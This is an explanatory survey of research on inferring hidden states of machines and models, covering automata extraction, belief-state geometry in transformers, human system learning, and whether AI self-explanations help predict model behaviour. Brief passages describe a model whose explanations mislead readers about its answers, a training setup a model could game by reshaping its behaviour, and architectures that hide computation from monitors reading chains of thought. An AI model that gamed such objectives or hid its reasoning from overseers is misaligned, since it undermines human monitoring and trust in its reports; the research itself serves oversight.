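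Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, changed the network so that researchers would not have to guess its states after training. The network learns a fixed number of reference points along with its other weights. At every step it calculates a new state, measures how similar that state is to each reference point, and replaces the state with a weighted average of the points. A temperature setting controls how much the most similar point dominates the average. Wang and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, a network that carries no other information between steps behaves exactly like a deterministic finite automaton.

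The altered networks were tested on the five Tomita grammars that an ordinary network of the same type had learned perfectly within an hour. Each had 50 reference points available but used only as many as the smallest correct automaton has states. The automata extracted from them were correct in all five cases.

No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses of every depth, because it would have to count without limit. For this task, Wang and colleagues used a network with a separate memory cell that can hold increasingly large numbers, training it on nesting up to depth 5 and testing it on depths of 10 to 20. With the larger training set, the standard version made mistakes on 33.4% of sequences of up to 100 symbols, and the best modified version on 0.1%. With a smaller training set, the figures were 47.2% and 18.9%.

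The altered network mostly used just two reference points, one for "accept" and one for "reject". It stored the number of open brackets in its memory cell. Someone who treated the two reference points as the network's whole state could not predict what it would do after three more closing brackets, because that depends on the count.

### What nobody can compute

Weiss and colleagues suspected that nobody could answer equivalence queries exactly. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved a similar result in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They considered recurrent networks that assign probabilities to strings and use a common type of unit, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. They showed that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every probabilistic finite automaton, whether the two give all strings the same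 probabilities.

If a network's numbers have unlimited precision, a single unit can store an unlimited list of digits as one fraction. Two such lists are enough to imitate any computer program. Comparing the network with an automaton would then mean answering questions about arbitrary programs that no algorithm can always answer.

Real networks have limited precision, so an exhaustive comparison is possible in principle, though not necessarily practical. Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered networks whose probabilities add up to 1, and asked how far such a network and an automaton can differ on a finite set of strings. Even approximating the largest difference is NP-hard, and they say that the argument extends to networks with limited precision. This is a worst-case result, so some cases, such as the Tomita networks, can still be easy. In other cases, somebody who has every weight, and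 a table that has passed every test so far, may have no feasible way to confirm that the table is right.

### Predicting without identifying the state

An experimenter who knows the true machine can separately measure how well a learner predicts the machine's outputs and how well the learner's memory reveals the machine's state. Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Compressed Recurrent Feedback in Tsetlin Machines*.

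A Tsetlin machine learns logical rules, such as "this bit is 1 and that bit is 0", which vote on the answer. People can read these rules directly, unlike a neural network's weights. In the recurrent version, a record of which rules applied at one step becomes part of the input at the next. Kumar and colleagues gave the machine 480 rules and compared two kinds of record. One recorded each rule separately. The other divided the rules into 48 groups and recorded only whether the number that applied in each group was odd or even.

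The experiments used six hidden machines, three with 6 state bits (up to 64 states) and three with 8 (up to 256 states). Each machine takes one of 16 inputs per step, and a small random circuit calculates each bit of the next state. The output is 1 if an odd number of the new state's bits are 1. The learners received the inputs and outputs but never the starting state, which was random.

| | 6-bit machines | 8-bit machines |
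| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs predicted by always naming the commoner one | 54.2% | 53.4% |
| Outputs predicted with combined record | 61.5% | 62.9% |
| Outputs predicted with full record | 62.2% | 63.5% |
| Outputs predicted with no record of rules | 61.9% | 63.8% |
| Outputs predicted by a recurrent neural network (GRU) | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| States identified from combined record | 1.1% | 0.09% |
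| States identified from full record | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| States identified by guessing | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The hidden state was far easier to identify from the full record than from the combined one, but the learner predicted almost equally well with either. It did as well with no record at all, because it still saw the last two inputs and its own previous prediction. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence here that a learner has stored the machine's state.

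The output indicates whether the machine's eight-bit state contains an odd or even number of 1s. An observer who knows seven of the bits, and considers the last equally likely to be 0 or 1, can predict the output no better than chance. But if the recent inputs happen to determine whether the number of 1s is odd, an observer can predict the output without knowing which state the machine is in.

The number of states was a poor guide to how hard a machine was to predict. The neural network predicted 88.3% of the outputs of one machine with 8 state bits, but only 54.8% for another of the same size, where always guessing the more common output would have scored 53.6%. Kumar and colleagues give no figure for an observer who has the table and keeps a belief state. Some of the network's errors may have been unavoidable, since the starting state was hidden.

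### Belief states as points in a triangle

A network that predicts a random source well might have to keep something like an ideal observer's belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states inside transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

The simplest example shows why predicting only the next symbol might not be enough. A source repeats a three-step cycle, outputting 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the source started would have these beliefs.

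| Seen so far | Belief about the next step | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after next is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | each of the three steps is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | certainly the random digit | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | "0" or "1", equally likely | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All three observers make the same prediction about the next digit but different predictions about the one after it. A network that kept only its next-digit prediction would do worse one step later.

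The main experiment used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle, with certainty about each state at a corner. The points for all possible letter sequences form a fractal, an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues then took these steps:

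1. They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. They did not show it the hidden states or the beliefs.
2. They ran it on every possible input sequence and recorded its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that the network's layers successively add to.
3. They calculated the ideal observer's belief for each sequence.
4. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to the three probabilities.
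5. They plotted the results in the triangle.

The plot closely matched the fractal. A regression on so many numbers might produce a pattern by accident, so Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the data and found the same pattern in the remaining 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence was paired with the wrong one, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle. The pattern appeared gradually during training.

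A second source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An observer of this source can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-bit probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). The beliefs could be read from all the layers together, but not from any single layer, including the last.

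These results all come from networks that learned sources with three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues also point out that they showed the beliefs are present in the network, but did not test whether it updates them by anything like Bayes' rule.

### How the network might calculate a belief

An ideal observer updates her belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. Its attention components can add up weighted contributions from earlier positions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a component could handle Mess3. It could start from the long-run probabilities and add a separate correction for each earlier symbol, equal to how much that symbol alone would change the probabilities of the present state.

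If the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the evidence a letter gives about the present state shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x per step. (The lamp observer's advantage shrank in the same way, by a factor of 1 − 2q.) With x = 0.15, each letter should have 55% of the weight of the letter after it. The attention in the trained network followed this rule closely. Adding up separate corrections does not give the ideal belief, and the activations at this point formed a different fractal from the ideal one. The next component of the network then brought the pattern close to the ideal.

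This is a better explanation than the regression alone. It explains why the weights have the values they do, and it predicted measurements in the middle of the network as well as at the end. But it covers only a one-layer network and one family of three-state sources.

Real text presumably depends on many hidden variables at once, which could make the belief state enormous. Ten lamps, each on or off, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states. But if the lamps are independent given what the observer has seen, ten probabilities are enough, one per lamp. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers simplify the belief state this way, representing beliefs about independent parts in separate sets of directions among the activations.

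Different hidden machines can also produce the same outputs, so it isn't obvious which machine's states a network should represent. For some sources, the most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that the representations in networks trained on such sources matched the compact description better than they matched an approximation using ordinary probabilities. An experimenter who looked only for the states she expected could have concluded that the network didn't represent any states.

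### Tests on larger models and natural text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether ready-made language models do this too. They gave six openly available models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 random sources, 30 of which they invented for the study. The models' weights stayed fixed, so whatever a model learned about a source had to be in its state. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

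Balcells and colleagues trained a linear regression probe on 1,000 positions near the end of each sequence and tested it on 4,000 others. The probe's best R² for each model and source was between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the belief than the correct next-letter probabilities did. They then altered the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

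This goes beyond showing that the information is present, but it is not conclusive. The next-letter probabilities are weighted sums of the probabilities in the belief, so changing the belief usually changes them too, and they may be what changed the predictions. Balcells and colleagues also chose sources that the models could already predict well.

A random string of letters is unlike ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid an eight-state machine in passages that look roughly like English. A language model wrote the passages while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, one for each state. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to a neighbouring one on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model, with 110 million weights, on about 100 million tokens of this text.

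An ideal observer who knew the ring's rules and exactly how each direction affected the writer could name the current direction 76.2% of the time. A probe on the smaller model did so 57.7% of the time, with an R² of 0.49 for the observer's belief. However, a control model reached an R² of 0.41 on the same text, even though it was trained on text that jumped between directions at random, with no ring to learn. Most of what the probe read must therefore have come from the model recognising the current direction from recent words. Only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the model had also learned which direction tends to follow which.

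Jerpelea found separate evidence for this by averaging the activations for each direction and testing how well the eight averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best for the model trained on the ring, but not for the controls. The circle accounted for only 38% of the variation between the averages.

### Good predictions from the wrong machine

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a less encouraging result by testing whether models treat different histories correctly. They studied games, logic puzzles and navigation, where a deterministic finite automaton determines which next steps are allowed. The models did well on existing tests, such as checking whether the next step they propose is allowed.

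Such a test can be easy to pass. Suppose 98% of the inputs to the three-state machine are z, and x and y make up 1% each. A model that always predicts 0 will be right about 99% of the time, though it has learned nothing about the states A, B and C.

The measures of Vafa and colleagues build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s. According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state of a minimal automaton exactly when every possible continuation is allowed after both or after neither. This gives two tests of a model:

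- Take two histories that lead to the same state. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Take two histories that lead to different states. The model should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other, and these should be the continuations that really distinguish the two states.

In the three-state machine, the inputs x and y both lead to A, so a model that makes different predictions after them fails the first test. The sequence x, z leads to B, and x, z, z leads to C. A further x gives 0 from B and 1 from C, so a model that always predicts 0 fails the second test because it treats B and C alike. Some states can be told apart only after several steps, so checking just the next step is not enough.

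By these measures, the models represented the underlying automata far less coherently than their next-step predictions had suggested. As a result, they could fail when Vafa and colleagues gave them related but slightly different tasks. A navigation model can learn to give correct directions along usual routes without having a consistent map, but it then has no good way to handle a detour.

A language model gives almost every continuation some probability, so these tests need a threshold below which a continuation counts as rejected, and the results can depend on that threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids the threshold by searching for adversarial sequences, which are chosen to bring out the model's mistakes. Each one it finds proves an error, as did the counterexamples from the email network, but finding none would not prove that the model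 had learned the right machine.

A sequel, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), repeatedly fits a trained model to new tasks, using small artificial datasets, and studies how the model extends the data to new cases. If the model has learned the machine's states, it should tend to give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, even on these new tasks. A model trained on planetary orbits, for example, should tend to learn functions that obey Newton's mechanics. This test doesn't require finding the state among the activations, but the result may also depend on the method used to fit the model to the new data.

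These findings are compatible with the belief-state experiments. Shai and colleagues trained networks on tiny sources until their predictions were close to ideal, and they note that board games and language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so any beliefs there would have to be compressed. The measures also differ. An R² of 0.95 is an average over many histories, so it allows bad mistakes on a few, while Vafa's tests pick out pairs of histories that would reveal such mistakes. A network can therefore approximate the state well most of the time and still fail to follow the machine's table.

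### Explaining a small network completely

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggested measuring an explanation by what it helps to prove. They trained small transformers to find the largest of several numbers and tried to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This proof is long and requires no understanding of the network, and for ten numbers it would take about 10¹⁸ runs. A shorter proof has to use how the network works. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most, so one can bound how badly each of these two steps can go wrong without running every combination.

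Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism led to better guarantees. The main obstacle was noise in the weights, which contain many small irregularities with no apparent purpose. A short proof has to allow for them all pushing in the wrong direction at once, so a correct account of the mechanism can guarantee much less than the network achieves.

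The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published a collection of much smaller networks that perform simple tasks in *AlgZoo* (2026). All have fewer than 1,500 weights. In one family, a recurrent network reads a list of numbers one at a time and then gives the position of the second largest. The version with four units that reads three numbers has 32 weights, and the researchers thought they more or less fully understood it. They had not managed to understand the version with 16 units that reads ten numbers, which has 432 weights, despite a lot of work.

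One proposed test of understanding this network is to estimate its accuracy from the weights, without running it on sample inputs, at least as precisely as sampling would with the same amount of computation. A plausible explanation is not enough to pass. Someone who cannot pass can still use the 432 weights to calculate the network's answer for any ten input numbers, with fewer than 3,000 multiplications.

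## Tests of whether explanations and internal access improve prediction

To test whether an explanation improves prediction, researchers can ask people or models to predict a machine's outputs with and without the explanation, and compare the results. They can test the effect of access to the machine's internal state the same way.

Such help can work in different ways. Suppose the neighbour behind the wall once glimpsed the light and has since kept a tally of several hundred pulls. Telling her that the tally is odd saves her some counting, but she could have worked it out herself. If she has never seen the light, telling her that it is on gives her a fact she could not have learned by counting. A visitor who doesn't know what pulling the string does needs to be told the rule. Prediction improves in all three cases, so the improvement alone does not show which kind of help someone received.

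### Learning a machine by operating it

Buchner and Funke (1993), psychologists in Bonn, studied how people learn to operate unfamiliar devices. In *Finite-state Automata*, they gave 68 students two simulated finite-state machines, one with 9 states and one with 46. The small one worked roughly like a ticket machine and the large one like a cash machine, but the students could not tell this from the button labels. At each step a student chose one button from each of three rows, clicked "OK" and saw the output.

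Every state had its own output, so the students could always see which state the machine was in. They lacked the transition function. Buchner and Funke thought of a student's knowledge as a partial copy of the machine's table, perhaps with mistakes in it. They proposed testing it by showing two parts of a transition and asking for the third:

- Given the present state and the input, what is the next state?
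- Given the present state and the next state, what was the input?
- Given the input and the next state, what was the state before?

In a deterministic machine, only the question about the next state is sure to have a single right answer. For example, if an x has taken the three-state machine to A, the machine could have been in any of its three states before that.

In the experiment, each student explored a machine for two rounds of 50 inputs, then spent a third round trying to reach a goal state as often as possible. After each round, the student answered ten questions about the machine's next state. Buchner and Funke could therefore measure how well students predicted the machine separately from how well they controlled it.

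Two of the three groups had a memory aid while they explored. After every six inputs, a window showed the last six steps, and students could also look back at older ones. (One of these groups could return the machine to an earlier state as well, but only about half of its members ever did.)

With the small machine, students who had the aid answered more questions correctly, and the differences between the groups accounted for about 18% of the variation in scores. With the large machine, the aid made no measurable difference to scores. The aid did not clearly help students control either machine. The table shows how often the average student reached the goal.

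| Machine | No aid | Aid | Aid with return option | Most possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 states | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 46 states | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 |

Almost everybody did so badly at this that a real benefit might not have shown up.

The aid displayed only what students had already seen, so a student with a perfect memory would not have needed it. Buchner and Funke suggest that it kept students from confusing similar transitions in memory. But students who had it also tried a larger number of different transitions on the small machine, so they may have predicted better partly because they had seen more of the table.

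In each machine, one row of buttons worked as an on/off switch, and another changed what the remaining buttons did. Students found the on/off switch easier to predict. In the small machine, "off" was a reset word because choosing it always led back to the initial state. Students could therefore predict its effect without paying attention to the present state.

### The sugar factory

Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, calls the two tasks system identification and system control, and says that experimenters normally have people do one and then the other. In a well-known earlier experiment, people had to control the system from the start. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked them in 1984 to run a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ. With workers and production both on a scale from 1 to 12, the rule is

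next production = 2 × workers − last production,

where results below 1 count as 1 and results above 12 count as 12. On about two-thirds of the steps, the program also moves the result up or down by one at random.

People who controlled the factory better tended to be worse at answering questions about it. Some psychologists took this as a sign of implicit learning, in which people learn to do something without being able to report what they know. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. The questions sample the factory's table, and people who soon reach the target and stay there see far fewer of its cells than people who keep missing.

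They tested this with 38 students, who had 60 steps to keep production near 9 and then answered 12 questions. In the second half of the steps, students who saw a greater number of distinct transitions were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and later answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of questions about transitions they had seen and 39% of questions about the others. An answer counted as correct if it was within one of the true value, so a blind guess would succeed at most a quarter of the time.

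However, the direct correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. A statistical procedure then divided the students into two groups, and in the larger group (28 students) the correlation was −0.73. That figure is hard to interpret because the procedure had sorted students by those same two scores.

A second experiment varied how much of the table people saw. One group kept the same target for three rounds of 20 steps, and the other had a new target each round. The group with changing targets saw more transitions, as intended, but answered fewer questions correctly.

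| Group | Different transitions seen | Correct answers out of 24 | Correct on transitions seen | Correct on other transitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same target | 31.1 | 9.7 | 47% | 38% |
| Changing target | 39.5 | 8.2 | 27% | 38% |

Buchner and colleagues found part of the reason in the questions about employing the fewest or the most workers. These choices always lead to the lowest or highest production, whatever it was before, so they too are reset words. The students with changing targets did relatively well on these questions, apparently because they had noticed a rule that covers many cells, even though they remembered few individual cells.

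The sampling explanation fits the first experiment and the group with one target, but seeing more of a table doesn't always help people predict. Practice at predicting may not help either. In another experiment Buchner describes, some people had to predict the next state of a system of numerical variables after every input. Contrary to expectation, they ended up knowing less about the system's structure.

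### Explanations of classifiers

Machine learning researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the model's output and predict what the model will do with an altered version of the input.

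Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that people could do well on earlier versions of these tests for the wrong reasons. Some explanations practically state the model's output. People can also work out the right answer themselves and assume the model will agree. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on examples other than the ones they explained, and balanced the examples by whether the model was right. They also required a guess for every example, and measured how well each person could predict before seeing any explanations.

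They collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 trained undergraduates. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to judge whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were of five kinds:

- LIME approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum of a few features.
- Anchor gives a rule that nearly always keeps the output the same.
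- A prototype explanation shows the most similar known case.
- A decision-boundary explanation shows, step by step, small changes that would reverse the output.
- A composite explanation combines the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations. The first two results columns and the last two split the same predictions in different ways.

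| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Accuracy beforehand | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME's on the personal records (95% interval from about 2 to 20 points) and the prototypes' on the counterfactual test (from about 1 to 18). With 20 comparisons, about one would be expected to look significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The other intervals are also wide, so the study may have missed moderate benefits from some explanations. People's ratings of an explanation did not seem to predict how much it helped them.

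Neither network retains information from one input to the next, and the participants saw the whole input, so they weren't missing any hidden state. Anyone with the weights could have calculated every output. The explanations could help only by replacing that calculation with something participants could do in their heads.

### Language models that explain themselves

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use a language model's explanation of its own answer to predict its answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is false, but it could still help the reader predict the model's answers.

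A true explanation can also mislead readers about a model's other answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. People judged that the explanations implied an answer to somewhat more than half of these questions. Precision is how often the model gave the implied answer when there was one. On yes-or-no questions about general facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards.

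These figures are less impressive than they look. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanation and gave the right answer might have done nearly as well. Chen and colleagues did not test readers without explanations. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) makes the general objection that it is hard to ensure people use the explanation rather than their knowledge of the world.

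One of Chen and colleagues' checks partly answers this. They took questions the model had answered correctly and made it argue for the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which is worse than chance. Readers who relied only on their own knowledge would not have been misled so badly.

People also rated how correct and logical the explanations were, but these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to help them predict its behavior.

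Chen and colleagues note that a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful account of it, but people could hardly use them to predict it. On Hempel's view, someone who has the weights and the text can explain the model's probabilities, but by the standard of simulatability, they have no explanation until they can use these to predict the model.

### Comparisons with and without the explanation

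Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. They collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on the same set of factual questions, and used two other language models as judges. Each judge saw a question and a model's answer, and predicted how that model would answer a follow-up question, both before and after seeing its explanation.

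| Judge | Average gain when the model reasoned before answering | Average gain when it explained afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 30 points | 32 points |
| Stronger | 15 points | 16 points |

In a smaller study with 50 of the questions, explanations from GPT-4 also improved people's predictions.

The stronger judge gained less because it could already predict more without help. On follow-up questions that included extra facts, it was right 62.7% of the time before it saw any explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right about 50% of the time. However, the judges could decline to guess if they thought the first answer didn't settle the second, and declining presumably counted as a failure. Some of the gain may therefore come from judges guessing more often rather than more accurately.

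The gains also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. One method replaced a word with a related one, so that "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. This method produced the weaker judge's largest gains in four of six comparisons. Adding facts to the question left the stronger judge little room to improve. A gain of "15 points" therefore reflects the judge and the questions as much as the explanations.

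*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a normalised measure of how much self-explanations improve prediction, which should stay informative as models become more capable. (One way to normalise is to divide the gain by the room for improvement, so that an increase from 60% to 75% counts the same as one from 90% to 93.75%.) The follow-up cases come from existing datasets, such as one on heart disease, rather than from artificial edits. By this measure, self-explanations helped a separate model predict the behaviour of every model in the study.

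The kind of explanation also affects how much it helps prediction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's own rationales with verbal descriptions of the parts of the input that most affected the output. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), step-by-step rationales were substantially more useful for prediction.

The same paper warns that language models used as judges can bypass the explanations. A capable judge can answer the follow-up question itself and expect the other model to agree. Comparing its predictions with and without the explanation removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. For example, a judge that reads GPT-4's statement that people in Morocco rarely eat pork learns something about Morocco as well as about GPT-4. If that fact helps the judge find the right answer, and GPT-4 is usually right, the judge's predictions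 improve even if GPT-4 didn't use the fact in its own answer. Researchers could check this by giving the judge the same facts without saying that they came from the model.

Longer outputs need a different test because readers can't be expected to predict their exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation states that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not how. In the paper's tests, explanations helped more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge. This may be because a rule about how to summarise applies to any article, while the explanation of one factual answer gives little evidence of which other facts the model has learned.

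*Self-CTRL* (2026) makes simulatability a training goal. An explanation scores higher if a judge can use it to predict what the model does. For example, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would be a poor policy but, if accurate, a very useful explanation, because it covers every prompt. If training can change the model's behaviour as well as its explanations, the model can also raise its score by becoming easier to describe.

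In most of these studies, the judge saw the question, which was the model's entire input, but lacked a usable version of the model's rules, including where the model's beliefs differ from the truth. An accurate self-explanation supplies a small part of those rules. Hong and Roth's results suggest that it also helps with some reasoning that a stronger judge can do alone.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

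*Looking Inward* (2024) tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an observer who has only watched it. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model relied only on the examples, it should have had no consistent advantage over the second.

The second model might do worse because it is less capable. To rule this out, the researchers trained pairs of models, such as Llama 70B and GPT-4o, to predict each other. Every model predicted itself more accurately than the other models predicted it (p < 0.01). The researchers regard this as evidence of introspection, by which they mean a model's access to information about itself that other models lack.

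That information need not be about the model's state, since both models can see the same prompt. The main difference is that the first model already has the weights that produce its behaviour, apart from changes made by the extra training, while the second has to infer that behaviour from examples. This is the difference between having a machine's table and having to identify the machine from outside.

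A model could also predict its own behavior without observing its internal state. If asked whether its answer to some question would begin with a vowel, it could work out the answer and check the first letter. It would be doing the calculation early, just as somebody can predict what one lamp will do by operating an identical one. This gives it an advantage over the second model, but it is a weaker ability than inspecting its own state.

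A model's advantage in predicting itself might also come from resemblance, in which case another model with nearly the same weights might predict it almost as well. To find out, researchers would have to compare self-prediction with predictions by increasingly similar models. If the advantage disappeared when the other model was very similar, we would have less reason to call it introspection.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also concludes that models benefit from privileged access to knowledge about themselves. In its test, a separate model reads an explanation and then makes the prediction, so the explanation must convey any self-knowledge in a form that another model can use. The paper infers that self-explanations reveal internal information that an external observer can't get. This can be true only if the observer lacks the weights or can't run the model, since anyone with the weights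 and the full text can calculate every activation.

### Reading the activations before the answer

One way to predict whether a model will make a mistake or refuse to answer is to ask it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* mentions work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who compared a model's statement about whether it knew an answer with its response when asked for the answer directly. Another way is to train a probe on activations recorded after the model has read the prompt but before it has written anything.

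Suppose X is the complete prompt, A the activations after the model has read it, and Y whether the model will refuse. For fixed weights, the prompt determines the activations, so

P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X).

Reading A therefore can't improve on the best possible prediction that somebody who knows the weights could make from X. But a typical predictor that sees only the prompt is another trained classifier, which doesn't have the model's weights and may be much smaller. If a probe does better than this classifier, the reason is that the model has already done a calculation that the classifier couldn't do.

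Learning a machine's internal state can help a great deal even when it only saves a calculation. For example, the earlier outputs of a large Blum-Blum-Shub machine normally determine its state, but learning the state directly makes prediction easy.

The saving is smaller for a language model. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, a typical answer has 500, and each token takes about one unit of work. An observer could estimate the chance of a refusal by generating 100 answers, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. If she reuses the stored results for the prompt, this takes 1,000 + 100 × 500 = 51,000 units. A probe needs the 1,000 units for the prompt and very little more. But if a refusal is recognisable from its first 20 tokens, she can stop each answer there and needs only 1,000 + 100 × 20 = 3,000 units. A probe should therefore be compared with short samples as well as full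 answers.

Neither method can predict the random draws. If a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, the best forecast for a single answer is "refusal", and it will be wrong 30% of the time.

A probe may also succeed just by detecting a prompt's topic. If a model refuses most prompts about explosives, a probe that detects the topic can forecast refusals, but a simple classifier could do the same from the text. Jerpelea's experiment with a control model showed how much a probe can gain from recent words alone. A better test would use pairs of prompts on the same topic, one that the model refuses and one that it answers.

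The equation also assumes that the observer has the complete prompt. If she sees only a user's latest message, the activations may contain information about earlier text that she could not calculate from that message. Researchers can separate this benefit from the benefit of using calculations the model has already done by giving the text classifier the full prompt too. Any advantage the probe still has comes from those calculations, and the rest came from the missing text.

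## What hides the state of deployed language models

If a language model's weights are fixed, its activations depend only on the text it has processed. Someone who uses the model through a website often sees only part of that text, and usually has neither the weights nor a record of how the company's computers did the calculation.

### The text as the state

In an ordinary transformer, the probabilities for the next token are a function of the weights and all the earlier tokens. The key-value cache saves time, but the software could recompute everything in it from the text. An observer who has the weights and the full text can therefore work out the model's state, just as someone who knows the lamp's starting position and has a record of every pull can work out whether it is on.

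She can still be unsure of the next token because the software usually draws it at random. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a pseudo-random generator produces a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 selects the first token, one from 0.6 to 0.9 the second, and a higher one the third. To predict the draw, she needs the generator's starting value, the seed, and how many numbers it has already produced. If the second token appears, she can infer that the number was between 0.6 and 0.9, which gives her a self-evidencing explanation. With a good generator, this won't help her predict the next draw.

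The text already records the results of earlier draws, so she doesn't need the seed to account for their effect. To reproduce a whole run exactly, she needs the weights, all the text from outside the model, the seed, the sampling settings and the exact arithmetic the computer used.

### Computation that leaves no text

Anyone with the weights and all the inputs can recompute a recurrent network's state too, but can't read that list of numbers like a sentence. Suppose one network tracks the lamp by writing "odd" or "even" after each pull, and another by changing a number among its activations. Someone without the weights can follow the first network by reading what it writes, but can't follow the second this way.

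Reasoning models are more like the first network. Before answering, they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and each new token goes back into the network as input. In a transformer, a result from one layer can affect only higher layers, at the same token or later ones, so a transformer with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers of calculation in sequence before a result has to pass through a written token. A chain of thought with 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000 layers in sequence. A recurrent network that passes its state along directly can do a calculation of any length without writing any text.

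Looped transformers send each token through the same block of layers several times, without writing anything between passes. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* that OpenAI had used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The method can save a lot of computing power. Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further.

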